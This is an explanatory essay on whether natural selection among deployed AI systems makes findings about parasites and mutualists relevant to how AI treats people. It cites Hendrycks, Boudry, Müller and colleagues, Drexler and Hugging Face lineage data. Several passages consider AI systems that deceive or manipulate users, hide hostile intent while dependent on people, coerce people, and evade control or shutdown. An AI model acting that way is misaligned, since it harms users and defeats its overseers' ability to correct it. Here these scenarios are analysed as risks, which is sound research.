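# Natural selection among deployed AI systems, and whether findings about parasites and mutualists apply to them

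## The argument from parasites and mutualists, and the objection that AI plans

Companies run many versions of artificial intelligence (AI) systems at once, copying and altering those that do well and withdrawing those that do badly. Several biologists and philosophers have asked whether this amounts to natural selection and, if so, whether biology can help predict how AI systems will treat the people they depend on. Biologists know a good deal about when a parasite spares its host and when two partners stay useful to each other, and writers on AI have found this both reassuring and alarming. Critics object that none of this applies to AI systems, because they can plan and evolution cannot. One reply is that competition and copying among deployed systems still produce natural selection across the whole population, even if every system plans.

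### Selection, parasites and mutualists

Natural selection is change in a population that occurs because variants with different inherited traits leave different numbers of copies. For example, a few cells in a large colony of bacteria may happen to carry a mutation that lets them survive an antibiotic. The drug kills most of the others, and the survivors divide and pass on the mutation. Before long the drug stops working on that colony, although neither the bacteria nor the doctor who prescribed it intended this.

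The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the requirements for natural selection in 1970, and *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) restates them as variation, heredity and differential propagation. Members of the population must differ, copies must resemble their originals, and some variants must leave more copies than others. These requirements don't depend on genes or living things, so natural selection can in principle happen in software. Biologists call the thing that gets copied a replicator. Genes are the replicators in animals, while the replicator in AI might be a model's weights (the numbers that training sets inside a neural network) or a written prompt. A variant's fitness is the number of copies or descendants it is expected to leave, relative to its rivals.

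Small differences in fitness compound. Suppose 1% of a customer-service agent's copies are a pushier version that leaves 10% more copies each month than the ordinary one. The ratio of pushy to ordinary copies starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each month, so after *n* months it is 1.1ⁿ/99. The pushy version makes up half the population after about 48 months and 99% after another 48, even if nobody wanted a pushier population.

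A parasite lives on another party, its host, and lowers the host's fitness. The rabies virus multiplies in a mammal's nervous system, often makes the animal aggressive, and spreads through its saliva when it bites. The animal almost always dies. A mutualist raises its partner's fitness as well as its own. According to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), the cells of plants and animals most likely began when a bacterium united with a host from another group of microbes, the archaea, at a time when each could still live alone. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply most of the cell's usable energy while the cell houses and feeds them.

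The words "parasite" and "mutualist" describe effects on fitness, regardless of intentions. Using either word also requires specifying the host. For an AI system, the host could be a single user, the firm that deploys the system, or human civilization. The effects on these hosts can differ, since a product might ruin some of its users while enriching the firm that sells it.

### What AI systems need from people

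AI systems can be compared to parasites and mutualists because they cannot yet keep themselves running. They need electricity, and people build and run the power plants. Data centres accounted for 1.5% of the world's electricity demand in 2025, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects about 3% by 2030. AI systems also need chips, which come from a very narrow supply chain. The research group Epoch AI estimates that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. AI chips also need special memory and packaging, and the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of these in 2025.

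The chips then wear out. AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-run effects of AI, estimates that they last about five to seven years, though some fail much sooner. The NVIDIA engineers Hoffman and Smith (2026) point out in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* that in a fleet of 10,000 or more, a failure rate of 0.01% guarantees a breakdown every day. People have to fix these breakdowns. OpenAI's job notice for a *Datacenter Hardware Operations Technician Lead, Industrial Compute* requires the technician to work on site in Abilene, Texas, five days a week.

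How long AI will depend on humans is disputed. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed watching for a "self-sufficient" AI population, one that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human died. In a later conversation, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave very different estimates. Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty. His reasons are mostly about the physical world: robots break down, their hands cannot yet match human ones, and chip workers have know-how they have never written down. He thinks that if the semiconductor industry's whole workforce vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks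 intact. The date matters to the argument from biology because a finding about how dependents treat their hosts applies only while the dependence lasts.

### Comfort and alarm from the same biology

In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry uses findings about parasites to offer reassurance about AI. Boudry's main claim is that people have so far domesticated AI, because developers and customers decide which systems get copied and they prefer obliging ones. The argument from parasites is a fallback in case some systems do start to replicate in the wild. Even then, Boudry writes, we should remember that "parasites almost never kill off their host populations", that viruses often become less lethal over time, and that arms races seldom end in permanent victory for one side. Boudry's earlier essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), uses the same evidence to argue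 against the idea that a single rogue AI could quickly overwhelm everyone.

The usual explanation is that a parasite that kills its hosts faster than it can reach new ones runs out of hosts. Even if this is correct, it applies to host populations and doesn't imply that individual hosts are safe. Rabies, for example, kills nearly every animal that falls ill with it but has not wiped out dogs or foxes. If the pattern held for AI with civilization as the host, extinction would be less likely, but any particular user or firm could still be harmed.

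A friendlier version of the argument draws on mutualists. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, presents the work of the biologists Paul Rainey and Hochberg, who suggest that humans and AI could one day function as a single "evolutionary individual", much as the two ancient microbes came to do. According to the science news service idw, they picture people supplying energy and reproduction while AI handles information. Rainey and Hochberg call the idea speculative and warn that AI that evolves by Darwinian processes could become unpredictable.

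Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, devote *Evolvable AI* (2026) to that warning. They separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which AI variants spread in an open environment and human control erodes. They conclude from experiments with self-copying programs that selfish replication in an ecosystem scenario reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. A summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026), also uses the rabies virus, but for the other side of the argument. It cites the virus to show that an organism can manipulate a far more intelligent host, so AI could become dangerous well before it matched human intelligence.

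Müller and colleagues also worry that an efficient self-replicator would eventually divert some of the resources that AI systems share with people and that people need. Electricity is an obvious candidate. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, data centres' demand for electricity grew by 17% that year, while overall demand grew by 3%. But that growth came from companies that chose to build data centres, so it is little evidence about runaway replicators. Müller and colleagues worry about control too, because any imperfect attempt to stop a population from reproducing selects most strongly for the traits that get around it, as antibiotics select for resistance.

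Boudry accepts that blind evolution of AI in the wild would be dangerous, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) note that they agree with him on this and say the dispute is over how close AI has come to evolving this way. Both sides, however, rely on biological findings about organisms that do not plan ahead.

### The objection that AI systems plan

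Viruses evolve without foresight in two respects. Mutations arise whether or not they would help, and a strain spreads according to how well it does now, regardless of the later consequences. When a mild strain replaces a deadly one, it does so because the deadly strain left fewer copies, not because any virus held back for the sake of the future.

A planning agent chooses its actions by predicting their consequences. It can foresee that an act would destroy something it needs, wait until that need has passed, and switch tactics without any change in what it inherited. Müller and colleagues expect something similar. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they think evolvable AI could improve its functioning "by design", whereas organisms must wait for a useful mutation. *Instrumental succession* (2026) takes a related objection further. It criticizes much speculation about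 AI for assuming that advanced systems will behave like organisms, even though AI is engineered rather than evolved.

Unlike a virus, which always needs hosts, an AI system that depends on people could plan to end that dependence. Cotra observes that AI systems bent on killing everyone would first have to become self-sufficient, or they would not survive either. They could work towards that in secret, partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they need. AI Impacts adds that a system would have to practise to be sure it could run a power grid and a chip industry, and people would probably notice. Even so, such a system would hold back only as long as it needed people.

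If an AI system can plan, its past good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will behave later. When a strain of virus has passed through a million hosts and done little harm, there is fair reason to expect it to do little harm to the next one, barring a mutation. An AI system that has behaved well for years while it depended on people may be well disposed, but it may also be hostile and waiting. The objection therefore weakens the reassuring use of biology more than the alarming one. Müller and colleagues fear deception and escape from control, and a planning system could arrive at both by reasoning, without selection.

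Boudry concedes one exception to the rule that exploiters spare what they exploit. Humans drove several species of large mammals to extinction in the late Pleistocene. Boudry answers that this was a contest between a uniquely intelligent species and large, dumb animals, whereas feral AI would face domesticated AI on our side. That may be right, but it replaces the general rule about parasites and predators with a forecast about which AI systems will be stronger. Boudry also doubts that present systems have any drives of their own, and thinks a wish for self-preservation would have to come from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. But a system can plan without such a wish, as long as it has a task and some ability to predict what will help with it.

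### The reply, in three premises

The reply grants that AI systems plan but holds that selection still acts on them. Pilgrim and colleagues describe market competition as an evolutionary dynamic in which incentives determine which agents survive, multiply and influence the next generation. Adaptation then comes from a process that "operates above the level of the individual agent". Similarly, every human firm plans, yet the practices common in an industry may be common because firms that did otherwise went bankrupt. On this view, an AI system's way of planning is another trait that its copies inherit, and the ways of planning that leave the most copies become the most common.

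Spelled out, the reply has three premises:

1. Deployed AI systems form a population. People or programs copy them, the copies inherit traits, and variants with different traits differ in how many copies they leave.
2. Selection settles which traits prevail in that population, more than deliberate design by developers or planning by the systems themselves.
3. The biological findings about parasites and mutualists rest on selection under particular conditions, and populations of AI systems share those conditions.

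The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that AI systems will come to meet Lewontin's requirements. To judge whether they will, one has to say what the population consists of. A base model is a trained network from which companies make many products, and a system prompt is the standing written instruction that turns it into a particular agent. A company may copy either a million times without changing the other. Boudry denies that the requirements hold where it matters, because once a model is deployed, its future copying does not depend at all on how well it deceives anyone. If that is true, deception could be common among AI systems without having an evolutionary explanation.

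The premise about selection requires more evidence, because a trait can be universal without having outcompeted any other. If every large developer trained its models to refuse requests for help with weapons, refusal would be everywhere because developers had chosen it. Selection can still involve human choice, and Darwin modelled natural selection on the work of animal and plant breeders, as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) notes. But breeders choose which variants to copy for particular traits, whereas nobody makes that choice in blind selection. People disagree about which of the two a market of paying customers resembles, and there is no agreed way to measure where a given deployment falls between them. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings useful but think regulators can do little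 with it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

Even a population under strong blind selection might not behave as parasites do. Selection restrains a parasite only if harming the host leaves the parasite with fewer copies. An AI variant that ruined its users but reached new ones just as fast would not lose copies this way. The problem is different if the host is civilization, because there is only one, so selection cannot favor variants that spared their civilization over variants that did not.

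The reply needs all three premises. Selection has nothing to act on without a population of inherited variants. If design or planning determines the outcome, researchers should study the intentions of developers or of the systems themselves. If the conditions differ from those studied in parasites and mutualists, AI systems may well evolve, but in directions that this research gives no reason to expect.

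Anyone who accepts the premises must accept the alarming findings as well as the comforting ones. The selection that might favour restraint towards a host would equally favour resistance to people's attempts to control a population, and Boudry agrees that attempts to eradicate feral AI would breed hardier strains. Suppose a developer withdraws every variant it catches deceiving users. If the three premises hold and some deceptive variants escape detection, the developer will keep copying those variants.

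## Which parts of deployed AI are copied, vary and compete

Companies that deploy AI copy model weights onto servers, reuse prompts and imitate each other's products. Weights, prompts and products could all evolve in principle, but some are much better candidates for natural selection than others.

### Conditions that hold by degrees

Lewontin (1970) pointed out in *The Units of Selection* that variation, heredity and differential propagation are enough for natural selection, even without scarcity. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster still makes up a growing share of the total. Likewise, AI products could undergo selection even in a market where every product gains users.

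Lewontin later applied these conditions to one trait at a time, in a version quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*. A company's agents might differ a lot in how chatty they are but hardly at all in how readily they lie. Selection could then change their chattiness but would have almost no effect on their lying.

Godfrey-Smith (2007) observes in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that biologists and philosophers often rely on short lists like Lewontin's when they extend evolutionary theory to new subjects such as culture. In a 2009 book, he proposed replacing the yes-or-no test with a set of scales. O'Connor (2012) explains in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* that populations that score high can evolve new and useful structures, while those that score low on any scale are weaker cases of the same process.

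One scale is how accurately things are copied. If offspring resemble their parents too little, each generation loses what the last one gained. Cells with nuclei make at most about one error per ten billion DNA letters they copy, and computers also copy files almost perfectly. But selection also needs variation. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, count most computer viruses as a marginal case because they spread without mutating. Copied model weights would be marginal too if people did not keep training them.

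Another scale is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, meaning the extent to which small changes in a trait produce small changes in fitness. A population can improve step by step on a smooth landscape, but on a rugged one, a slightly altered version may do far better or far worse than its parent. The landscape for prompts may be fairly rugged, since adding one word can sometimes change what an agent does.

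The degree to which success depends on an individual's own traits can also vary. Burian (2010) gives the example of twins, one of whom is killed by lightning before having children while the other has many. If the twins are identical, better genes can't explain why the survivor had more children. Similarly, an AI agent may spread because its maker bundled it with a popular office program, rather than because of the agent's own traits.

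O'Connor doubts that one number can capture a population's position on such a scale. A landscape that is half flat and half rugged could have the same average ruggedness as one that is moderately uneven throughout, yet populations on them would evolve differently. Godfrey-Smith accepts rough scores and treats the scales as an aid to thought. For AI, asking how strongly selection acts on a particular trait of a particular kind of copy is more useful than giving the whole field a score.

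### The case that AI meets the conditions

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI will meet each of Lewontin's conditions. AI systems will vary because armies, companies and private users will adapt them to different purposes. Groups of varied models also tend to be more accurate than any single model, which gives developers another reason to build them.

Hendrycks calls heredity "retention" and requires only that new versions resemble old ones. A developer can meet this condition by customising an existing model, by having one model imitate another, or even by training a model from scratch with the data and design that worked last time.

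Accurate and efficient systems will spread further than others. Hendrycks adds that systems that only appear useful will also find buyers. He also argues that a system that is hard to switch off, perhaps because its owner's business depends on it, will outlast one that is easy to switch off.

Most of this is a forecast about future agents, but Hendrycks also gives a historical example. As websites grew more complex, Microsoft's Internet Explorer displayed many of them badly, and users left for rivals such as Google's Chrome. Microsoft eventually replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

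The example also suggests that Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet. Browsers vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others, but few people would use parasitology to predict what the next browser will be like. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the conditions but deny that Hendrycks's conclusions follow. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* similarly argues, about culture, that one can always define "Darwinian" broadly enough to cover a given case, so the better question is how useful the label is. For AI, it is useful only if one can specify what people or programs copy and why some copies come to outnumber others.

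### Five candidates

The table lists the most plausible replicators in deployed AI. A persona here is a character that a model plays. Users can spread a persona by pasting its text into new conversations. A generation is the time from one altered version to the next. These lengths are rough guesses because good measurements are scarce.

| Candidate | What people or programs copy | What varies | What counts as fitness | Length of a generation |
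|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model weights | The numbers that training set | Skills, knowledge, general dispositions | Use across all products built on the model, and later models derived from it | Several months to a year |
| Fine-tuned versions | Base weights plus the changes from further training | Specialised skills, tone, what the model refuses | Downloads, customers and further versions | Days to months |
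| System prompts and agent set-ups | Written instructions, lists of tools and the code that links them | Instructions, tools, permissions | Number of deployments that reuse the set-up | Hours to weeks |
| Personas | A character's name, style and typical claims | Manner, beliefs, appeals to the user | Number of conversations in which the character reappears | Minutes to weeks |
| Firms | Routines and business models, through growth and imitation | Prices, safety practices, release policies | Growth, survival and number of imitators | Years |

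It is not always obvious what counts as one individual. Godfrey-Smith discusses groves of quaking aspen, in which apparently separate trees grow from one root system and are arguably a single organism. If a company runs the same weights on a million servers, one could likewise count a million individuals or one large one. The number of copies is a fair measure of how well a variant is doing against its rivals. But the copies are identical, so they add no variation for selection to act on.

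The candidates are also nested. A prompt runs on fine-tuned weights, which descend from a base model, which a firm owns. The same trait can therefore gain at one level and lose at another. Lewontin describes a mutation in some of the particles inside the cells of the mould *Aspergillus*. Mutant particles crowd out normal ones within a colony, but a colony with only mutant particles dies, so selection among colonies keeps the mutation in check. Similarly, a prompt might spread from team to team within a company because it raises each team's monthly sales, while it slowly drives away the company's customers.

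A higher level can also stop selection at a lower one. O'Connor explains that an animal's cells have lost much of their capacity to evolve independently, because the animal sets aside a few cells for reproduction and the fate of the others depends mostly on their position in the body. Similarly, when a company makes every team use one approved prompt, its prompts stop competing with each other, and only the company's overall success affects how widely the approved prompt spreads.

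Personas and firms are copied less exactly than model weights. A computer can duplicate weights perfectly, but people who imitate a rival's business have to rebuild it from what they can see. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, warn that models of cultural selection tend to leave out this kind of rebuilding. If everyone who copies a persona reshapes it in the same direction, the persona will change even if no version of it outcompetes another.

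### Lineages on Hugging Face

The best public records of AI lineages come from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download and adapt. It hosted over 300,000 models in August 2023, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). Two years later, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) counted 1.86 million, so the number had doubled roughly every nine months.

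Many developers list the model they built theirs from, and Laufer and colleagues used these listings to draw family trees. One tree begins with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and has 147 members. Granite 3.1 had eighteen direct offspring, but only two of those had offspring themselves. Some other lineages run to nearly 40 generations, though many families consist of one popular ancestor and a large number of descendants without offspring. Some models leave far more descendants than others, but most lineages are too short for selection to accumulate many small improvements.

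To measure heredity, Laufer and colleagues compared the labels that developers attach to their models, such as the licence, the languages and the task. Models in the same family were much more alike than random pairs. But siblings were more alike than parent and child, whereas random mutation would make them less alike. If a model has twenty labels and each of its offspring changes two at random, each offspring differs from its parent in two labels and usually from its sibling in four. The greater similarity between siblings means that people who adapt a model tend to make the same changes to it.

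Parent and child models had different licences in about 15% of 320,065 cases. Of these changes, 84% fit a single ordering, broadly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Models also drifted towards supporting only English, and their documentation became shorter and was more often automatically generated. Laufer and colleagues suspect that pressure from the market or from developers' habits explains these trends.

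This is weak evidence of selection, however. If 100 models with restrictive licences each had one child, and 15 of the children switched to a permissive licence, the population would change even though every parent left the same number of descendants. Showing selection would require evidence that permissively licensed models leave more descendants. Licence and task labels also reveal little about behaviour, because two models with the same labels can behave very differently towards users.

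Downloads are closer to a measure of fitness. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads across 851,000 models, looking closely at the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks from June 2020 to August 2025. Only 2,875 models, about 0.3% of the total, ever made the weekly top 200, but they accounted for half of all downloads. There were 53,000 weekly places in all, so each of these models held one for about 18 weeks on average. Longpre and colleagues add that better or more efficient versions typically appear well within a year.

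Developers' shares of downloads also change over time. Google, Meta and OpenAI together drew between 40% and 60% of downloads before late 2022 but only a marginal share by 2025, when the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen together had 14%. These figures depend partly on whether one credits a download of a fine-tuned model to its maker or to the maker of the base model. Longpre and colleagues consider both methods valid.

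Downloads can also reflect luck. Automatic tests for vLLM, a program for running models, kept downloading OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone was using. Longpre and colleagues found so many downloads like these that they counted only downloads from a model's first year for much of their analysis.

Hugging Face also leaves out most of the market. Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate that closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. Outsiders usually can't tell which closed models descend from which.

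### How fast selection could work

The pushy customer-service agent, with its 10% advantage per month, needed about 96 months to go from 1% of the population to 99%. The same calculation works for generations of any length. Going from 1% to 99% multiplies the ratio of new variant to old by 9,801. If the new variant leaves 1 + *s* copies for each copy the old one leaves, the change takes ln(9,801)/ln(1 + *s*) generations, so it takes fewer years when generations are shorter.

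| Advantage per generation | Generations from 1% to 99% | Two generations a year | One a week | One an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 924 | 462 years | 18 years | 38 days |
| 10% | 96 | 48 years | 22 months | 4 days |
| 100% | 13 | 7 years | 3 months | 13 hours |

Hendrycks argues that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. That might be true of programs that copy and edit themselves, but not of base models that take months to train. At two generations a year, a base model with a 10% advantage would need 48 years to displace its competitors. Prompts are more likely to undergo rapid selection, since a company can revise and copy them every day.

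Variants with large advantages spread even faster. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments in which Spiegelman and colleagues let an enzyme copy strands of RNA. When they added a chemical that interferes with copying, ordinary strands doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, the mutant would go from 1% to 99% of the strands in about 52 minutes.

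The formula assumes that the advantage stays constant, which is doubtful for AI because a prompt's effect depends on the model that runs it. If a company copies prompts weekly and changes its base model once a year, a prompt with a 10% advantage can spread from 1% to about 59% in the 52 generations between changes. The new model may then respond differently to the same prompt, and the advantage could shrink or reverse. Frequent changes of base model therefore limit how much selection on prompts can achieve.

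### Whether selection reaches whole systems

Eric Drexler objects in *The Resource Frame* (2026) that selection doesn't act on AI systems as it does on organisms. An organism survives or dies as a unit, so evolution shapes all its features around survival and reproduction. In machine learning, he argues, selection operates on parameters, architectures and training procedures, and "not whole systems facing survival pressures". Developers keep what performs well on the tasks they care about, which don't include the system's own survival.

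Drexler is right that the process inside a training run differs from natural selection. In the usual method, a program measures a model's errors, calculates how each weight contributed to them and adjusts the weights slightly. It repeats this many times, usually on a single set of weights, so no variants compete to leave copies. Drexler adds that even a poor intermediate version supplies information that improves the next one, while an organism that fails to reproduce contributes nothing.

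Selection could still act once training is over. Biologists distinguish replicators, such as genes, from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* calls interactors, such as the animals that carry those genes. An interactor deals with its environment as a cohesive whole, and its success affects which replicators leave more copies. With AI, the weights or the prompt could be the replicator and the finished product the interactor. Customers keep or cancel the product without seeing the weights, and the developer copies or retires the weights accordingly. Drexler grants that people deploy systems according to how well they serve human purposes.

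This reply works less well when there is no stable whole. As Drexler notes, a single "system" may call on dozens of models for one brief task. If customers leave a travel-booking service because its search model is poor, its translation model is used less too. A good gene can likewise end up in a sickly animal, but over many animals the gene's own effect tends to show. The same may be true of a model that many products use.

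Drexler's example of fleet learning, in which the copies of a deployed system pool their experience and all receive the same update, is harder to answer. No lasting differences build up between copies, so selection can act only between fleets.

Boudry quotes Drexler in support of the claim that a deployed model's future copying doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. That is nearly true of a single running copy, because one conversation hardly affects whether a developer keeps a model. But fitness is a property of a variant, across all its copies, and a million conversations together might affect the developer's decision. If misleading users makes them likelier to renew their subscriptions, and the developer keeps whichever version gets the most renewals, the more misleading version will spread, even if no individual copy gains anything by it. How often this happens has to be measured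 and can't be inferred from how models are built.

Drexler has a related worry that selection for pleasing people could produce systems that give users what they appear to want while harming them, much as social media feeds can become addictive. Drexler therefore accepts that selection pressures on AI are real, and mainly disputes what they favour.

### Traits that cross between lineages

In most animals, traits pass mainly from parents to offspring, so a lineage that gains an advantage tends to keep it. AI companies, however, publish research, release code and borrow ideas from each other. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection weakens as innovations spread between lineages in this way. A simple calculation supports their argument. If a variant has a 10% advantage for four generations before its rivals copy the feature responsible, it grows from 1% of the population to only about 1.5%.

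But the feature has spread, and one can treat it, rather than the model, as the replicator. Quantization, for example, stores a model's weights less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Longpre and colleagues found that quantized models rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025, as developers applied the method to other people's base models. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that bacteria also pass genes between unrelated lineages, and bacteria have still evolved resistance to antibiotics.

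Selection is likely to produce different results when companies can copy individual features from each other's products. When traits are inherited together, selection for one also spreads the others. But a company that can copy a single feature can take what made a rival's product popular without any bad behaviour that came with it.

Techniques and prompts are easy to copy on their own, but dispositions in a model's weights are harder to separate from the rest of the model. Developers can merge the weights of two models, which Laufer and colleagues compare to sexual reproduction, but merged models made up only 1.3% of downloads in 2025, down from 3.8% in 2023. A disposition will therefore often spread because the same model has useful skills.

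Boudry and Friederich also point out that AI may change in large leaps, when engineers replace a design instead of adjusting it. Hendrycks would say that the new design still inherits something if it reuses old data or methods. That may satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but the new design could resemble the old one only slightly. A company that replaces its model will probably check that the new one can perform the old one's tasks, but may not notice whether the old model's other behaviors have carried over.

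### A handful of base models

A few companies train the base models behind most AI products, and selection is unreliable in small populations because chance can outweigh differences in fitness. Biologists call these chance effects genetic drift. One standard way to calculate them is the Moran process. At each step, one member of the population leaves a copy, which replaces a member chosen at random, and fitter members are more likely to leave copies.

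In a population of *N*, a single newcomer with *r* times the fitness of its rivals eventually takes over with probability (1 − 1/*r*)/(1 − 1/*r*ᴺ). In a population of 10,000, a newcomer with a 10% advantage has about a 9% chance, compared with 0.01% for one with no advantage. In a population of ten, the chances are about 15% and 10%, so a small advantage matters much less. A newcomer with twice the fitness of its rivals would take over a population of ten about half the time. If one of ten base models came to dominate the market, it would therefore be risky to infer that any particular trait had helped it, unless the trait's effect was large.

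There are many more fine-tuned models and prompts than base models, so selection among them can be much more reliable. But those built on the same base model probably share many of its dispositions. If a base model is equally deceptive under every prompt its customers use, selection among those prompts can't change how honest it is. Prompts and further training alter behaviour, but it isn't clear how far they can alter a model's deeper dispositions. Selection is likely to have the most variation to act on in traits that are easy to change, such as tone or persistence in selling. It will have the least in traits that only a new base model can change, because few base models compete and each generation takes months.

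## Whether market choice is breeding or blind selection

For now, people decide which AI systems get copied. Developers choose which versions to release, customers choose which ones to pay for, and both can think about the consequences. Nobody chooses which bacteria survive in a patient taking antibiotics. If human choices determine which traits spread among AI systems, bred species such as dogs and wheat may be better guides to AI than viruses are.

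### Why the answer matters

Breeding and blind selection both satisfy Lewontin's conditions, so the definition of natural selection doesn't show which one a market resembles. *The causes of COVID-19* quotes Caponi and Brandon, who regard artificial selection as a type of natural selection. Hendrycks also sets the distinction aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology.

Boudry and Friederich argue that the difference between breeding and blind selection matters a great deal for prediction. A wild animal usually leaves more young if it defends itself and takes food from its rivals. A dog that attacks people may leave none, because its owner kills it or stops it from breeding. They think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" broadly enough to include breeding when he argues that AI undergoes it, but then predicts selfish AI from what biologists know about blind selection alone.

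The reassuring observation that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts comes from organisms whose reproduction nobody controls, so it is weak evidence about AI systems that people still breed.

One would predict the temperament of a new dog breed from what its breeders want and how well they can judge temperament. One would predict how much harm a parasite will do from how harming its host affects the number of new hosts it reaches. For AI, the breeding approach means studying buyers and developers, while the parasite approach means studying how systems spread.

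### The case for breeding

In *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin distinguished two ways in which breeders change animals. In methodical selection, a breeder works towards a particular trait. In unconscious selection, people keep the animals they like best, and the breed changes without anyone planning it.

Boudry and Friederich consider something domesticated to the extent that people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems pass it easily, since people developed GPT-5 rather than GPT-4 producing it as offspring after competing in the wild. Designers can also direct variation by deciding what to change in the next version, but Boudry and Friederich think control over selection matters more. A developer who altered prompts at random would still be a breeder if people chose which ones to keep.

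Domestication in this sense doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. The argument implies only that AI systems will have the traits their breeders favour. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* identifies the breeders as designers, programmers, consumers and regulators, and argues that most of them want friendly, cooperative systems. If a chatbot encourages suicide, for example, its maker will hurry to change it.

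Boudry and Friederich argue that competition between companies need not weaken this control, since flying became safer in a competitive market. Airlines that neglect safety can lose customers and pay heavy damages. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the resulting settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although some critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

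Plane crashes are public, however, and investigators can usually find out what caused them. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its makers understand so little of how it works. They answer that a technology with many uses will also face many kinds of tests and rules, and that poor understanding doesn't make selection blind. Breeders improved crops for millennia without knowing about DNA, though their experiments sometimes went wrong. New potato varieties, for instance, were often poisonous.

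### Many selectors and many stages

In April 2026, Müller and colleagues made much the same distinction with their breeder and ecosystem scenarios, but they considered the comparison with domestic animals falsely reassuring. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quoted their objections and answered each one. The magazine *Quillette* published a version of his response in May as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and *PNAS*, which had published Müller and colleagues' paper, published a condensed version in July.

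Müller and colleagues object that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, alter and share the models. Users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread, and Müller and colleagues think this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from the decisions of thousands of people, who often had no plan for the breed. He adds that breeders with different tastes will select for different traits in AI, so one dangerous type is less likely to prevail.

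Boudry is right that selection doesn't become blind just because many people take part in it. But variety among breeders protects against a bad trait only if they disagree about that trait. Dog breeds differ in size and shape, yet nearly all tolerate people, because nearly all owners want that. AI users may likewise want different things and still share a preference for systems that hold their attention. A trait that serves this preference could spread almost everywhere, even if it harms many users.

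The second objection is that later selectors can undo the work of earlier ones. A developer may select for docility, but then a social media platform may select for engagement, and criminals for skill at attacking computers. Suppose a developer's tests remove nine in ten manipulative versions of an agent and none of the others, so that the ratio of manipulative to ordinary versions falls tenfold. If the remaining manipulative versions then leave 10% more copies each month than the ordinary ones on a platform that rewards engagement, the ratio returns to its old value in about 24 months.

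Boudry accepts that this could happen but denies that it would be blind selection. Tobacco companies made cigarettes addictive for profit, and he thinks people who breed harmful AI would be responsible in the same way. He sees no need to call the AI selfish or manipulative, just as there is no need to say that poodles' genes manipulate people into liking fluffy dogs.

This answer works better for criminals than for platforms. A criminal who keeps the most effective hacking agent is deliberately choosing that trait. A platform may use a program that promotes whatever keeps people reading, and this may favor agents that make readers angry even if the managers never asked for them. People still set up the program and profit from it, so they bear some responsibility. But predicting which agents will spread would require studying what keeps people reading, because the managers' intentions don't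 specify it.

### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues also object that farmers breed animals for traits such as milk yield or coat colour, which don't affect a farmer's ability to control them. AI developers, by contrast, select for cognitive ability. People can control cattle largely because people are more intelligent, so breeding smarter cattle would reduce that advantage. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, millennia of breeding made farm animals easier to control, but selecting AI for intelligence will make it better at deceiving people and escaping.

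Boudry answers that an ability doesn't come with a desire to use it against people. Developers have improved chess programs for decades, and the programs now play far better than the best humans but are no harder to control than before.

Chess programs are a limited test of this, because nothing they learn about chess helps them mislead their developers. A general agent learns how people reason and how computers work, which could help it mislead them. Boudry may be right that intelligence does not give a system a motive to escape, but any harmful disposition that arises for another reason would be more dangerous in a more capable system.

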